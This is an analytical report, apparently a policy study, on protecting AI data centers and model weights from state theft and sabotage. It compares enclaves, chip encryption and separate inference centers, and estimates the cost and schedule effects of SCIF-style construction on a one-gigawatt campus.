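RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a strategy for small buildings designed from the start to resist attacks by the most capable states. The laboratory trains its model elsewhere and installs the finished version in the building. Engineers divide the system into partitions and use data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. They prove mathematically that the protocols between the partitions behave as intended. After that, the software stays fixed and very few people may enter.

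*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a presentation about protecting an AI data center from a state attacker, describes a similar design. The team listed the steps the center had to perform and cut every feature it could do without. The result had no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly anyone on site, and it worked intermittently, with delays. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", though their slides give little of the evidence behind that judgment.

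RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says builders could use technology that already works. It also urges interested parties to start detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody had built one by August 2026.

A diode controls the direction of data but not the amount, and answers have to leave the center, so the outgoing side still needs a limit or a strict check on what passes through. A bigger weakness is that the center protects only its own copy of the weights, and a thief can instead target the campus where the laboratory trained them. The center is more useful to an agency that wants to hide its questions and be sure that nobody has altered the model, because a less secure copy elsewhere doesn't matter much for those purposes.

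### When training fills the campus

Training changes the weights constantly, so every chip in the run needs access to them. If one run uses all of Abilene, all 32 halls become part of the enclave, and the owner saves much less by drawing a boundary. The bandwidth limit could still work at the edge of the campus, because a training run takes in a lot of data but needs to send little out.

The SL5 draft confines each enclave to a single facility but leaves unclear whether a campus of eight buildings counts as one facility. It requires hardened, alarmed conduits for enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted, while ordinary SCIF rules require them only for unencrypted traffic. An owner who might want one enclave across several buildings should lay the conduits before paving the roads.

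Training across several campuses is even harder. The sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model's weights, and sending two terabytes at one megabit a second would take six months. The draft suggests carrying updates between sites on drives once a day, but calls this speculative. A laboratory that depends on long-distance training would probably have to give up either that method or the strict limit.

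In principle, chip encryption is better suited to a training run that spans the whole campus, because it comes with the chips and doesn't require thicker walls, but it would have to work on every chip in the run. A separate inference center doesn't help protect the run, since it receives the model only after training.

A laboratory could do the early training in ordinary halls and finish in a secure enclave. But a spy who copied the model just before the move would get much of its value. The laboratory also can't be certain when a model will become dangerous enough to need the strictest protection, and that might happen halfway through a run, when the chips are already in ordinary halls.

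### A hidden device in the enclave wall

A transmitter hidden in the wall doesn't use the network exit, so the bandwidth limit can't stop it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys the ways such a device might send data out, including through the air, solid walls, power lines and cooling water. (MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) In some laboratory experiments, devices have sent several megabits a second through metal. At two megabits a second, sending the compressed weights in the example would take six days. Those experiments used good equipment on clean, flat surfaces over short distances, so a device buried in a real building would probably send data more slowly.

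MIRI argues that defenders should limit leakage to a few kilobits a second rather than try to stop every leak. This is much cheaper, and owners could do it in existing halls with metal enclosures, filters, deliberate noise, sensors and surprise inspections. At five kilobits a second, stealing the two-terabyte model would take about a century, or six years if it were compressed. The example design encloses groups of eight racks rather than a whole hall, which would avoid some of the rebuilding that makes late shielding difficult.

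This finding is promising but tentative because it comes from a three-week study. The study also assumed an international agreement under which inspectors monitor a site and its owner suffers badly if caught cheating even once, whereas a foreign intelligence service would lose much less if its hidden device were found in Texas.

A bug in the wall can threaten chip encryption by picking up signals that reveal the encryption key, which is small enough to leak even at a few kilobits a second. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. But the key is useless without the encrypted weights, so a laboratory that combines encryption with a bandwidth limit forces the thief to get both.

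Securing only a small enclave makes it practical to observe its construction. If Abilene's expected peak workforce were spread evenly over its 32 halls, each hall would have about 156 workers. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, about 30 observers for every 100 workers, one hall would need about 47 observers and the whole campus would need 1,500. A commercial owner could manage 47 observers but is unlikely to hire 1,500.

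### Sabotage and stolen ideas

None of the three approaches protects shared power or cooling. An attacker who disables a shared substation shuts down the enclave along with everything else, and encryption does not slow overheating when the chillers stop.

Most SCIF construction would add little security to the power and cooling plant, because soundproof walls and radio shielding do not protect a transformer. Tracking the equipment, restricting the drawings and controlling access would help more.

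A small inference center could have its own generators and chillers, with a second center elsewhere as a backup. Comer and Young's design allows for interruptions, which is fine for analysis that can wait until the next day. An emergency service would need a more reliable version.

All three approaches also struggle to protect research ideas. A hundred pages of plain text come to about 300 kilobytes and would pass through a one-megabit-per-second limit in under three seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that important insights have no natural "size defense". Encrypting the chips doesn't stop a researcher from describing the training code from memory.

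To protect ideas, the rooms that matter are those where people talk and write. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for insights. The second-highest includes radio shielding, soundproof rooms and noise on the windows to prevent eavesdropping. The highest adds isolated facilities, specially vetted staff and a ban on remote work. Some cybersecurity specialists they consulted doubted that the physical measures were worth the cost, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential for defending against states.

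The SCIF rules fit this problem well because the government designed them largely for rooms where people discuss secrets. A laboratory worried about protecting its training methods may benefit more from one office built to SCIF standards in San Francisco than from shielding a server hall in Texas.

### Which rules for which rooms

| Approach or threat | Rooms that need SCIF-style construction | Most useful precautions during construction |
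|---|---|---|
| Weight enclave | Halls that hold weights, and rooms with connected workstations | Independent approval of the plan, observers, photographs of open walls, checks on materials, few openings |
| Chip encryption with today's chips | Halls where the chips handle protected weights | The same, plus tracking servers and chips from the factory |
| Chip encryption with tamper-resistant chips | Perhaps only the room for the key service | Tracking and testing the chips |
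| Separate inference center | All secure areas of the small building | The full SCIF sequence |
| Sabotage | None for this purpose | Restricted drawings, vetted suppliers, controlled access to power and cooling |
| Theft of ideas | Offices and meeting rooms | Soundproofing, and a search for hidden devices before staff move in |

The inference center is the best candidate for formal accreditation, because an intelligence agency that wanted to use it for classified work could sponsor it. An enclave on a commercial campus would more likely need a private certifier.

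An owner has to choose the enclave's location before signing the construction contract, because the observers, conduits and separate utilities all depend on it. The four halls in each Abilene building share a utility hall, so it would be awkward to protect one hall and leave its neighbors to an ordinary crew. Protecting a whole building is more sensible, though it raises the minimum from 3% of the server space to 12.5%. One building could be enough for a laboratory that uses its most dangerous model internally and trains it elsewhere under equally good protection. If the laboratory trains that model across all eight buildings, the owner has to apply the enclave's construction rules to every server hall until chips can resist physical attack. The owner can still use ordinary commercial practice for offices, parking lots and warehouses that have no access to protected information.

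## What the measures cost and how long they take

Applying the strict rules to one building instead of eight should cut the cost of following them by roughly seven-eighths, but no developer has published a price for building an AI campus to SCIF standards. The closest evidence comes from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Army and companies that build SCIFs, and their figures differ widely.

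### What the NSA pays

The NSA is adding large office buildings to its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, and it sends Congress a budget sheet for each one. The agency's *FY 2022 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2021) priced Building 4 of the East Campus at $573 a square foot, and its *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025) priced Building 5 at $751. Both sheets require SCIF standards for "the entire structure", so neither price is an average of secure and ordinary rooms. The parking garages are priced separately, at around $100 a square foot.

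These unit prices leave out the garage, utilities, contingency and supervision, which brought Building 4 to $802 million. They also leave out another $201 million that the NSA expected to spend from other budgets on furniture, computers and security equipment. Prices also rose quickly. In the National Security Agency's *FY 2023 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2022), Building 5 was a $756 million project of about 816,000 square feet. By June 2025 it had shrunk to 760,000 square feet, but its authorized cost had grown to $965 million. Nothing in the sheets ties the increase to stricter security, and general construction inflation probably explains much of it.

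Commercial estimates are in the same range. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts SCIF construction at $350 to $1,000 a square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that it often costs more than $500.

Building 5 is an office, so its price is an imperfect guide to the cost of a server hall. It has conference areas, a dining area and soundproofed partitions, which a server hall mostly doesn't need. A server hall has far heavier power and cooling, and more openings to seal. Crusoe puts the Abilene campus at about four million square feet, and its computers draw 824 megawatts, so the campus has about 4.9 million square feet per gigawatt of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that everything except the computing hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt. At Abilene's ratio, that is about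 $2,900 a square foot, nearly four times the price of Building 5. Most of the difference is machinery that would cost about the same in a building with ordinary walls.

### The premium over ordinary construction

Comparing a secure building with an ordinary one of the same kind gives a better measure of the added cost. The Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) includes a worked example that prices an ordinary military office building at $503 a square foot. Building 5 costs 49% more. Large buildings usually cost less per square foot, and the department's size discount would lower the ordinary office's price to $463, which raises the difference to 62%.

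Not all of that gap is due to the SCIF rules. Building 5 also has a full basement and redundant power, and its price allows for inflation during construction, which will last until late 2028. But stronger protection against terrorism doesn't explain the gap, because the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) excludes such protection from standard unit costs, and the NSA lists it separately.

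The most detailed published premium is old. In 2012 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gave planners a worksheet of factors to add together and multiply by the cost of an ordinary office. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more inside the United States, they add up as follows:

| Item | Without radio shielding | With radio shielding |
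|---|---|---|
| Extra construction | 70% | 140% |
| Security administration | 80% to 120% | 90% to 130% |
| Total | 150% to 190% | 230% to 270% |

Security administration, meaning the people who plan and watch over the work, can cost as much as the physical changes. In the Corps' example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a brigade headquarters needed $1.5 million of extra construction and $1.7 million of security administration. The guidance expired in 2014. It probably overstates the cost of minimum compliance, because even its lowest-threat category assumes a team observing the construction, which the domestic SCIF rules don't require. It may be more accurate for an owner who wants observers.

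*2025 MOCA Report Quantifying MCP*, a newer study by the consulting firm MOCA Systems (2025), examined why military buildings cost more than private ones. It estimates the highest grade of security features at 6% to 13% of construction cost. Getting workers through maximum security and several checkpoints adds another 17% to 21%, for a total of 23% to 34%. The evidence for these numbers is thin. The access figure comes from estimating software, and the features figure comes from a SCIF builder's web page and a *Forbes* guide to home security systems.

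The NSA's own sheets suggest that securing the work costs much less. Their line for "special costs", which covers personnel clearances and time lost to escorting workers, came to $15 million for Building 4 and $10 million for Building 5, or 2.4% and 1.4% of the cost of the main buildings and garages. The true figure is probably higher, because contractors who expect delays at the gate can include the cost in their ordinary prices. Still, the Corps' worksheet would have given a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars. The NSA already has a guarded campus at Fort Meade and contractors who know its security procedures, but an AI developer in Texas would have to pay for both.

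Shielding could cost more than the Corps assumed. The *In Compliance* article "SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design" explains that the SCIF specification's method, foil between layers of wallboard, can't meet a tougher NSA standard that calls for as much as 100 decibels of shielding. Meeting that standard takes a six-sided metal enclosure with special doors and filters. The SL5 Task Force's draft sets the same figure, but only for racks, which need much smaller enclosures.

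Small SCIFs cost more per square foot. The Corps' size factor is 60% for rooms under 5,000 square feet and 30% for the largest. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* points out that halving a 600-square-foot SCIF doesn't halve its price. An enclave that fills a whole data center building is large enough to avoid this extra cost.

### Chips and buildings

Computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the building and its machinery account for the rest. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates about $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, with two-thirds going to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power. The investment research firm Bernstein has a lower range of $34.6 billion to $39.5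 billion, depending on the chips, according to the Chinese news report *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

In an earlier Bernstein breakdown, from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third of all spending, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers. The walls and floors account for far less.

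Applying the Corps' 70% to everything except the chips gives almost $10 billion per gigawatt. That overstates the cost of SCIF construction, because a transformer doesn't cost 70% more when it serves a secure room. The Corps meant its percentages for the cost of an office, so they make more sense applied to floor area.

### Approval, accreditation and clearances

Area Development says accrediting a SCIF usually takes 12 to 18 months, depending on its size and program. It warned in early 2025 that this could double under the expected revision of ICD 705, which had not taken effect by mid-2026. Much of the paperwork and inspection happens during construction, so accreditation doesn't add the full 12 to 18 months to the construction schedule.

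The accrediting official has to approve the construction security plan before the contract is awarded, and this is the wait that can't overlap with construction. The government doesn't appear to publish average waiting times for this step, but the NSA's schedule for Building 5 gives an upper limit. The NSA started designing the building in December 2021 and planned to award the contract 30 months later, in June 2024, with construction taking another 52 months. By comparison, Crusoe went from first sketches at Abilene to a working building in about 18 months.

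Most of those 30 months probably have little to do with secrecy. MOCA Systems describes a military planning and budgeting process that often takes five to seven years, even for barracks. Congress also pays for Building 5 in yearly installments. A private owner that already had the money and a certifier available when needed could move much faster.

Shielding also adds time. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises builders to schedule time for ordering materials, testing the finished enclosure and repairing it if it fails. Repairs are awkward for a commercial project because testing comes near the end, when the tenant is waiting to install its chips.

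New domestic SCIFs don't need builders with security clearances. In 2024 and 2025, the Defense Department's vetting agency typically took around eight months to process a Top Secret case and four or five months for a Secret one. A company also can't request clearances without a government contract that calls for them. It would do better to hire observers who have recently worked on classified projects, whether or not they currently hold clearances, than to seek clearances for its builders.

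### The NSA's Utah data center

The closest precedent for a secret AI campus is the data center the NSA built at Bluffdale, Utah, to store and process intelligence. Construction took more than three years, from January 2011 to 2014, although the NSA had expected to open the site in the autumn of 2013. It cost about $1.5 billion, not counting the computers. The site was built for 65 megawatts, less than a tenth of what the computers at Abilene use.

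Security rules don't seem to have caused the delay. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2013 that electrical failures had destroyed equipment ten times in 13 months, and that Army Corps of Engineers investigators thought the builders had bypassed normal quality controls to save time. An independent inspector with the power to stop work might have shortened the project.

DPR Construction, which later ran the Abilene site, was one of the three companies in the joint venture that built the Utah center, so at least one leading AI builder already knows how a classified data center project works.

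The Utah data center cost about $23 million per megawatt in the prices of the time, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $14 million for a modern AI campus without chips. That implies a premium of at least 65%. However, a 65-megawatt site can't spread its fixed costs over as much capacity as a one-gigawatt campus can, and some of the extra money paid for offices and other support buildings.

### Limiting the crew to U.S. persons

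Restricting who may work on a project makes hiring harder in a labor market that MOCA Systems already considers significantly constrained. Immigrants hold about a quarter of U.S. construction jobs, but a rule limiting work to U.S. persons would not exclude all of them, because citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum all qualify.

The Pew Research Center and other groups have estimated that very roughly 13% to 15% of construction workers are unauthorized immigrants. Many of them can't lawfully work on any site, so a contractor that already checks documents properly would lose none of those workers. The rule would mainly affect people with a work permit but no green card, such as those with pending asylum cases. They might be 5% of the workforce, though nobody counts them precisely and policy changes can move the number quickly. In a crew of 5,000, the rule would exclude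 about 250 people if the contractor already checks documents properly, and as many as 750 if it doesn't. The electrical trades, which dominate data center work, employ fewer immigrants than drywall or roofing, so the real numbers may be lower.

Suppose the owner had to raise all wages by 10% to replace them. MOCA Systems cites research finding that a federal wage law raised labor costs by 20.2% and total construction costs by 7.2%, which implies that labor is about 36% of the total. A 10% raise would then add about 3.6%, or $500 million on a $14 billion building program. That is a high estimate, because labor is probably a smaller share of the cost of a data center, where machinery is so expensive. Even $500 million is less than the cost of a one-month delay, so an owner would do better to pay the higher wages than to wait for workers.

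### A one-gigawatt example

The example campus has one gigawatt of server power and costs $44 billion, 32% of which is for everything except the chips. The security premium applies only to that 32%, so a premium of 27%, near the middle of MOCA Systems' range, adds about $3.8 billion to the construction cost ($44 billion × 0.32 × 0.27).

The other evidence gives a wide range around that figure. The office-based rows use the campus's 4.9 million square feet and the $503 office cost.

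| Basis for the premium | Extra construction cost for one gigawatt |
|---|---|
| NSA Building 5 compared with an ordinary office | $1.2 billion |
| MOCA Systems, security features and site access | $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion |
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, without shielding | $3.7 billion to $4.7 billion |
| U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, with shielding | $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion |
| Utah data center | About $9 billion |

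The two middle rows agree closely, but neither source is strong enough for that to mean much.

The cost of a delay is the number of months lost times the value of a month. One guide to that value is Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, which together supply about a gigawatt. If Anthropic gets only part of that capacity, a full gigawatt is worth more. Another guide is the cost of idle equipment. Spreading $30 billion of chips over five years comes to $500 million a month, and financing $44 billion at 8% a year adds about $300 million a month. The example uses a round $1 billion, which may be too high for an owner who learns of the delay early and can postpone the chips.

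A reasonable central guess is that the measures would add six months. Crusoe's team started clearing land less than three months after its first meeting, and finishing a design and getting it approved before signing contracts could easily add three months to that. If security checks then took up about a fifth of the crew's working time, a 16-month build would take roughly three months longer.

| | All eight buildings | One building as an enclave |
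|---|---|---|
| Extra construction | $3.8 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Six months' delay | $6.0 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Total | $9.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

The enclave column assumes that the other seven buildings open on time. By the Corps' factors, radio shielding would add about $2 billion to the full-coverage column and $250 million to the enclave column. Full coverage costs about 22% of the campus's price, and the enclave costs about 3%.

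Observers are a small part of either total. At the ratio the Soviets used in Washington, one building with four halls would need about 190 of them. Even at $200,000 each, they would cost less than $40 million a year. It would be harder to find that many people who know both construction and surveillance devices than to cover their pay.

The next table changes one assumption at a time for full coverage.

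| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months lost | 6 | 0 to 12 | $3.8 billion to $15.8 billion |
| Value of a month | $1 billion | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | $6.8 billion to $15.8 billion |
| Security premium | 27% | 9% to 65% | $7.3 billion to $15.1 billion |
| Cost of everything but chips | $14 billion | $11.5 billion to $14 billion | $9.1 billion to $9.8 billion |

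The estimate depends most on the number of months of delay, which is also the least certain figure and could be zero. The Information reports that data centers already wait for gas turbines, cooling systems, grid connections and local approval. If a campus can't get power until next autumn, a security review that ends in the summer doesn't delay it. But if the site has power and the chips are on their way, each week of review costs about $230 million.

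An owner can reduce this number by writing the security plan while negotiating for land and power, and having a certifier approve each building separately. It can also schedule the enclave last, so that its slower construction doesn't delay the other buildings. If the enclave causes no delay, its cost falls to about $500 million.

A national rule requiring full coverage would be very hard to justify. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that builders will complete 183 gigawatts of US data center capacity by 2032. At $3.8 billion per gigawatt, securing all of it would cost nearly $700 billion, before counting any delay. Most of the data centers will never hold a frontier model's weights.

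### The cut in risk that would pay for it

A security measure pays for itself if the loss from a theft, multiplied by how much the measure reduces the chance of theft, exceeds the measure's cost. The size of the loss depends on who bears it. A thief who copies a model saves roughly what it would cost to train one. Ten months of the example campus would cost $10 billion, a plausible training cost for the most expensive models. A government worried about a rival's military use of the model might put the harm at many times that.

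| Loss from a theft | Reduction that justifies full coverage | Reduction that justifies the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 98 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 points | 1.2 points |
| $1 trillion | 1 point | 0.1 point |

In the first row, full coverage makes sense only if it cuts the chance of theft from nearly 100% to nearly zero. No construction rule can do that while attackers have easier ways in.

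If the chance of a theft during the life of the campus is 20%, and one theft in ten would depend on something a spy did during construction, perfect construction security would lower the risk by two percentage points. The enclave would then be worth building if a theft would cost more than about $60 billion, and full coverage would be worth it if a theft would cost more than $490 billion. Both probabilities are invented for illustration, and someone with access to classified intelligence might choose very different ones. On these numbers, a company that counts only its own losses would probably build neither, but a government could reasonably want the enclave. This difference is a good argument for the government to pay part of the cost or make the enclave a condition of land or loans.

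If a training run fills all eight buildings, the enclave figures no longer apply, and the owner has to choose between paying for full coverage and accepting the risk.

The loss from sabotage is easier to estimate. If an attack like the cheap one described to Harris and Harris stopped the whole example campus for six months to a year, the lost time would cost $6 billion to $12 billion, so lowering the risk of such a stoppage by one percentage point is worth $60 million to $120 million. Restricting access to the electrical drawings and photographing walls before they are closed should cost far less than that and take almost no time.

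Controlling where equipment comes from is more expensive. MOCA Systems estimates that a strict rule to buy American goods adds 8% to 15% to construction costs, and that a looser rule that also accepts goods from friendly countries adds 1% to 8%. It calls these figures informed estimates. At the looser rule's average of 3%, the owner of the example campus would pay about $400 million more, and would recover that if the rule cut the risk of sabotage by four to seven percentage points. The owner could spend much less by applying the rule only to transformers, switchgear and controllers that can stop the whole site.

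### Speed against security

The case for speed is that delaying a campus gives rivals time to catch up. Six months is a long time in AI, and the lost time is certain, whereas a theft might never happen. Slow approval in the US could also push developers to build abroad, where the US government has less control over the contractors and the site. Van Nieuwerburgh lists delays among the dangers for the lenders now financing data centers, and a company that runs short of money would struggle to pay for security.

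People who put security first, such as Aschenbrenner, reply that stealing a model would let a rival catch up faster than any construction delay would. Building faster would then help the thief as much as the owner.

Suppose a laboratory is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, and a theft would erase the whole lead. If full coverage delays the laboratory by six months, it has to cut the chance of theft by 50 percentage points to make up for the delay. An enclave that delays one-eighth of the computing by six months sets the laboratory back by the equivalent of about three weeks, so it has to cut the chance by only six points. The case for speed is stronger than the case for full coverage, but the choice between speed and an enclave is much closer.

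That comparison leaves out several things that could change the answer. A laboratory with other campuses can keep training while one is late, so it would lose less than six months. A rival would also need a great many chips to use a stolen model, and chips are two-thirds of the cost of a campus. But a rival that already has enough chips and lacks only the model would gain the most from a theft. The delay also happens only once, whereas a device hidden in a building could help a spy steal every model trained there for years, so the laboratory might never rebuild its lead.

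The two sides disagree less about precautions that can be taken while the project is waiting anyway. A $500 million enclave that opens on the original date adds about 1% to the cost of the campus, so an advocate of speed has little reason to object to it. Sites like Colossus are harder cases. xAI had a building there and quickly found power for it, which left little waiting time to use, and even a three-month review would have lengthened the 122-day schedule by about three-quarters.
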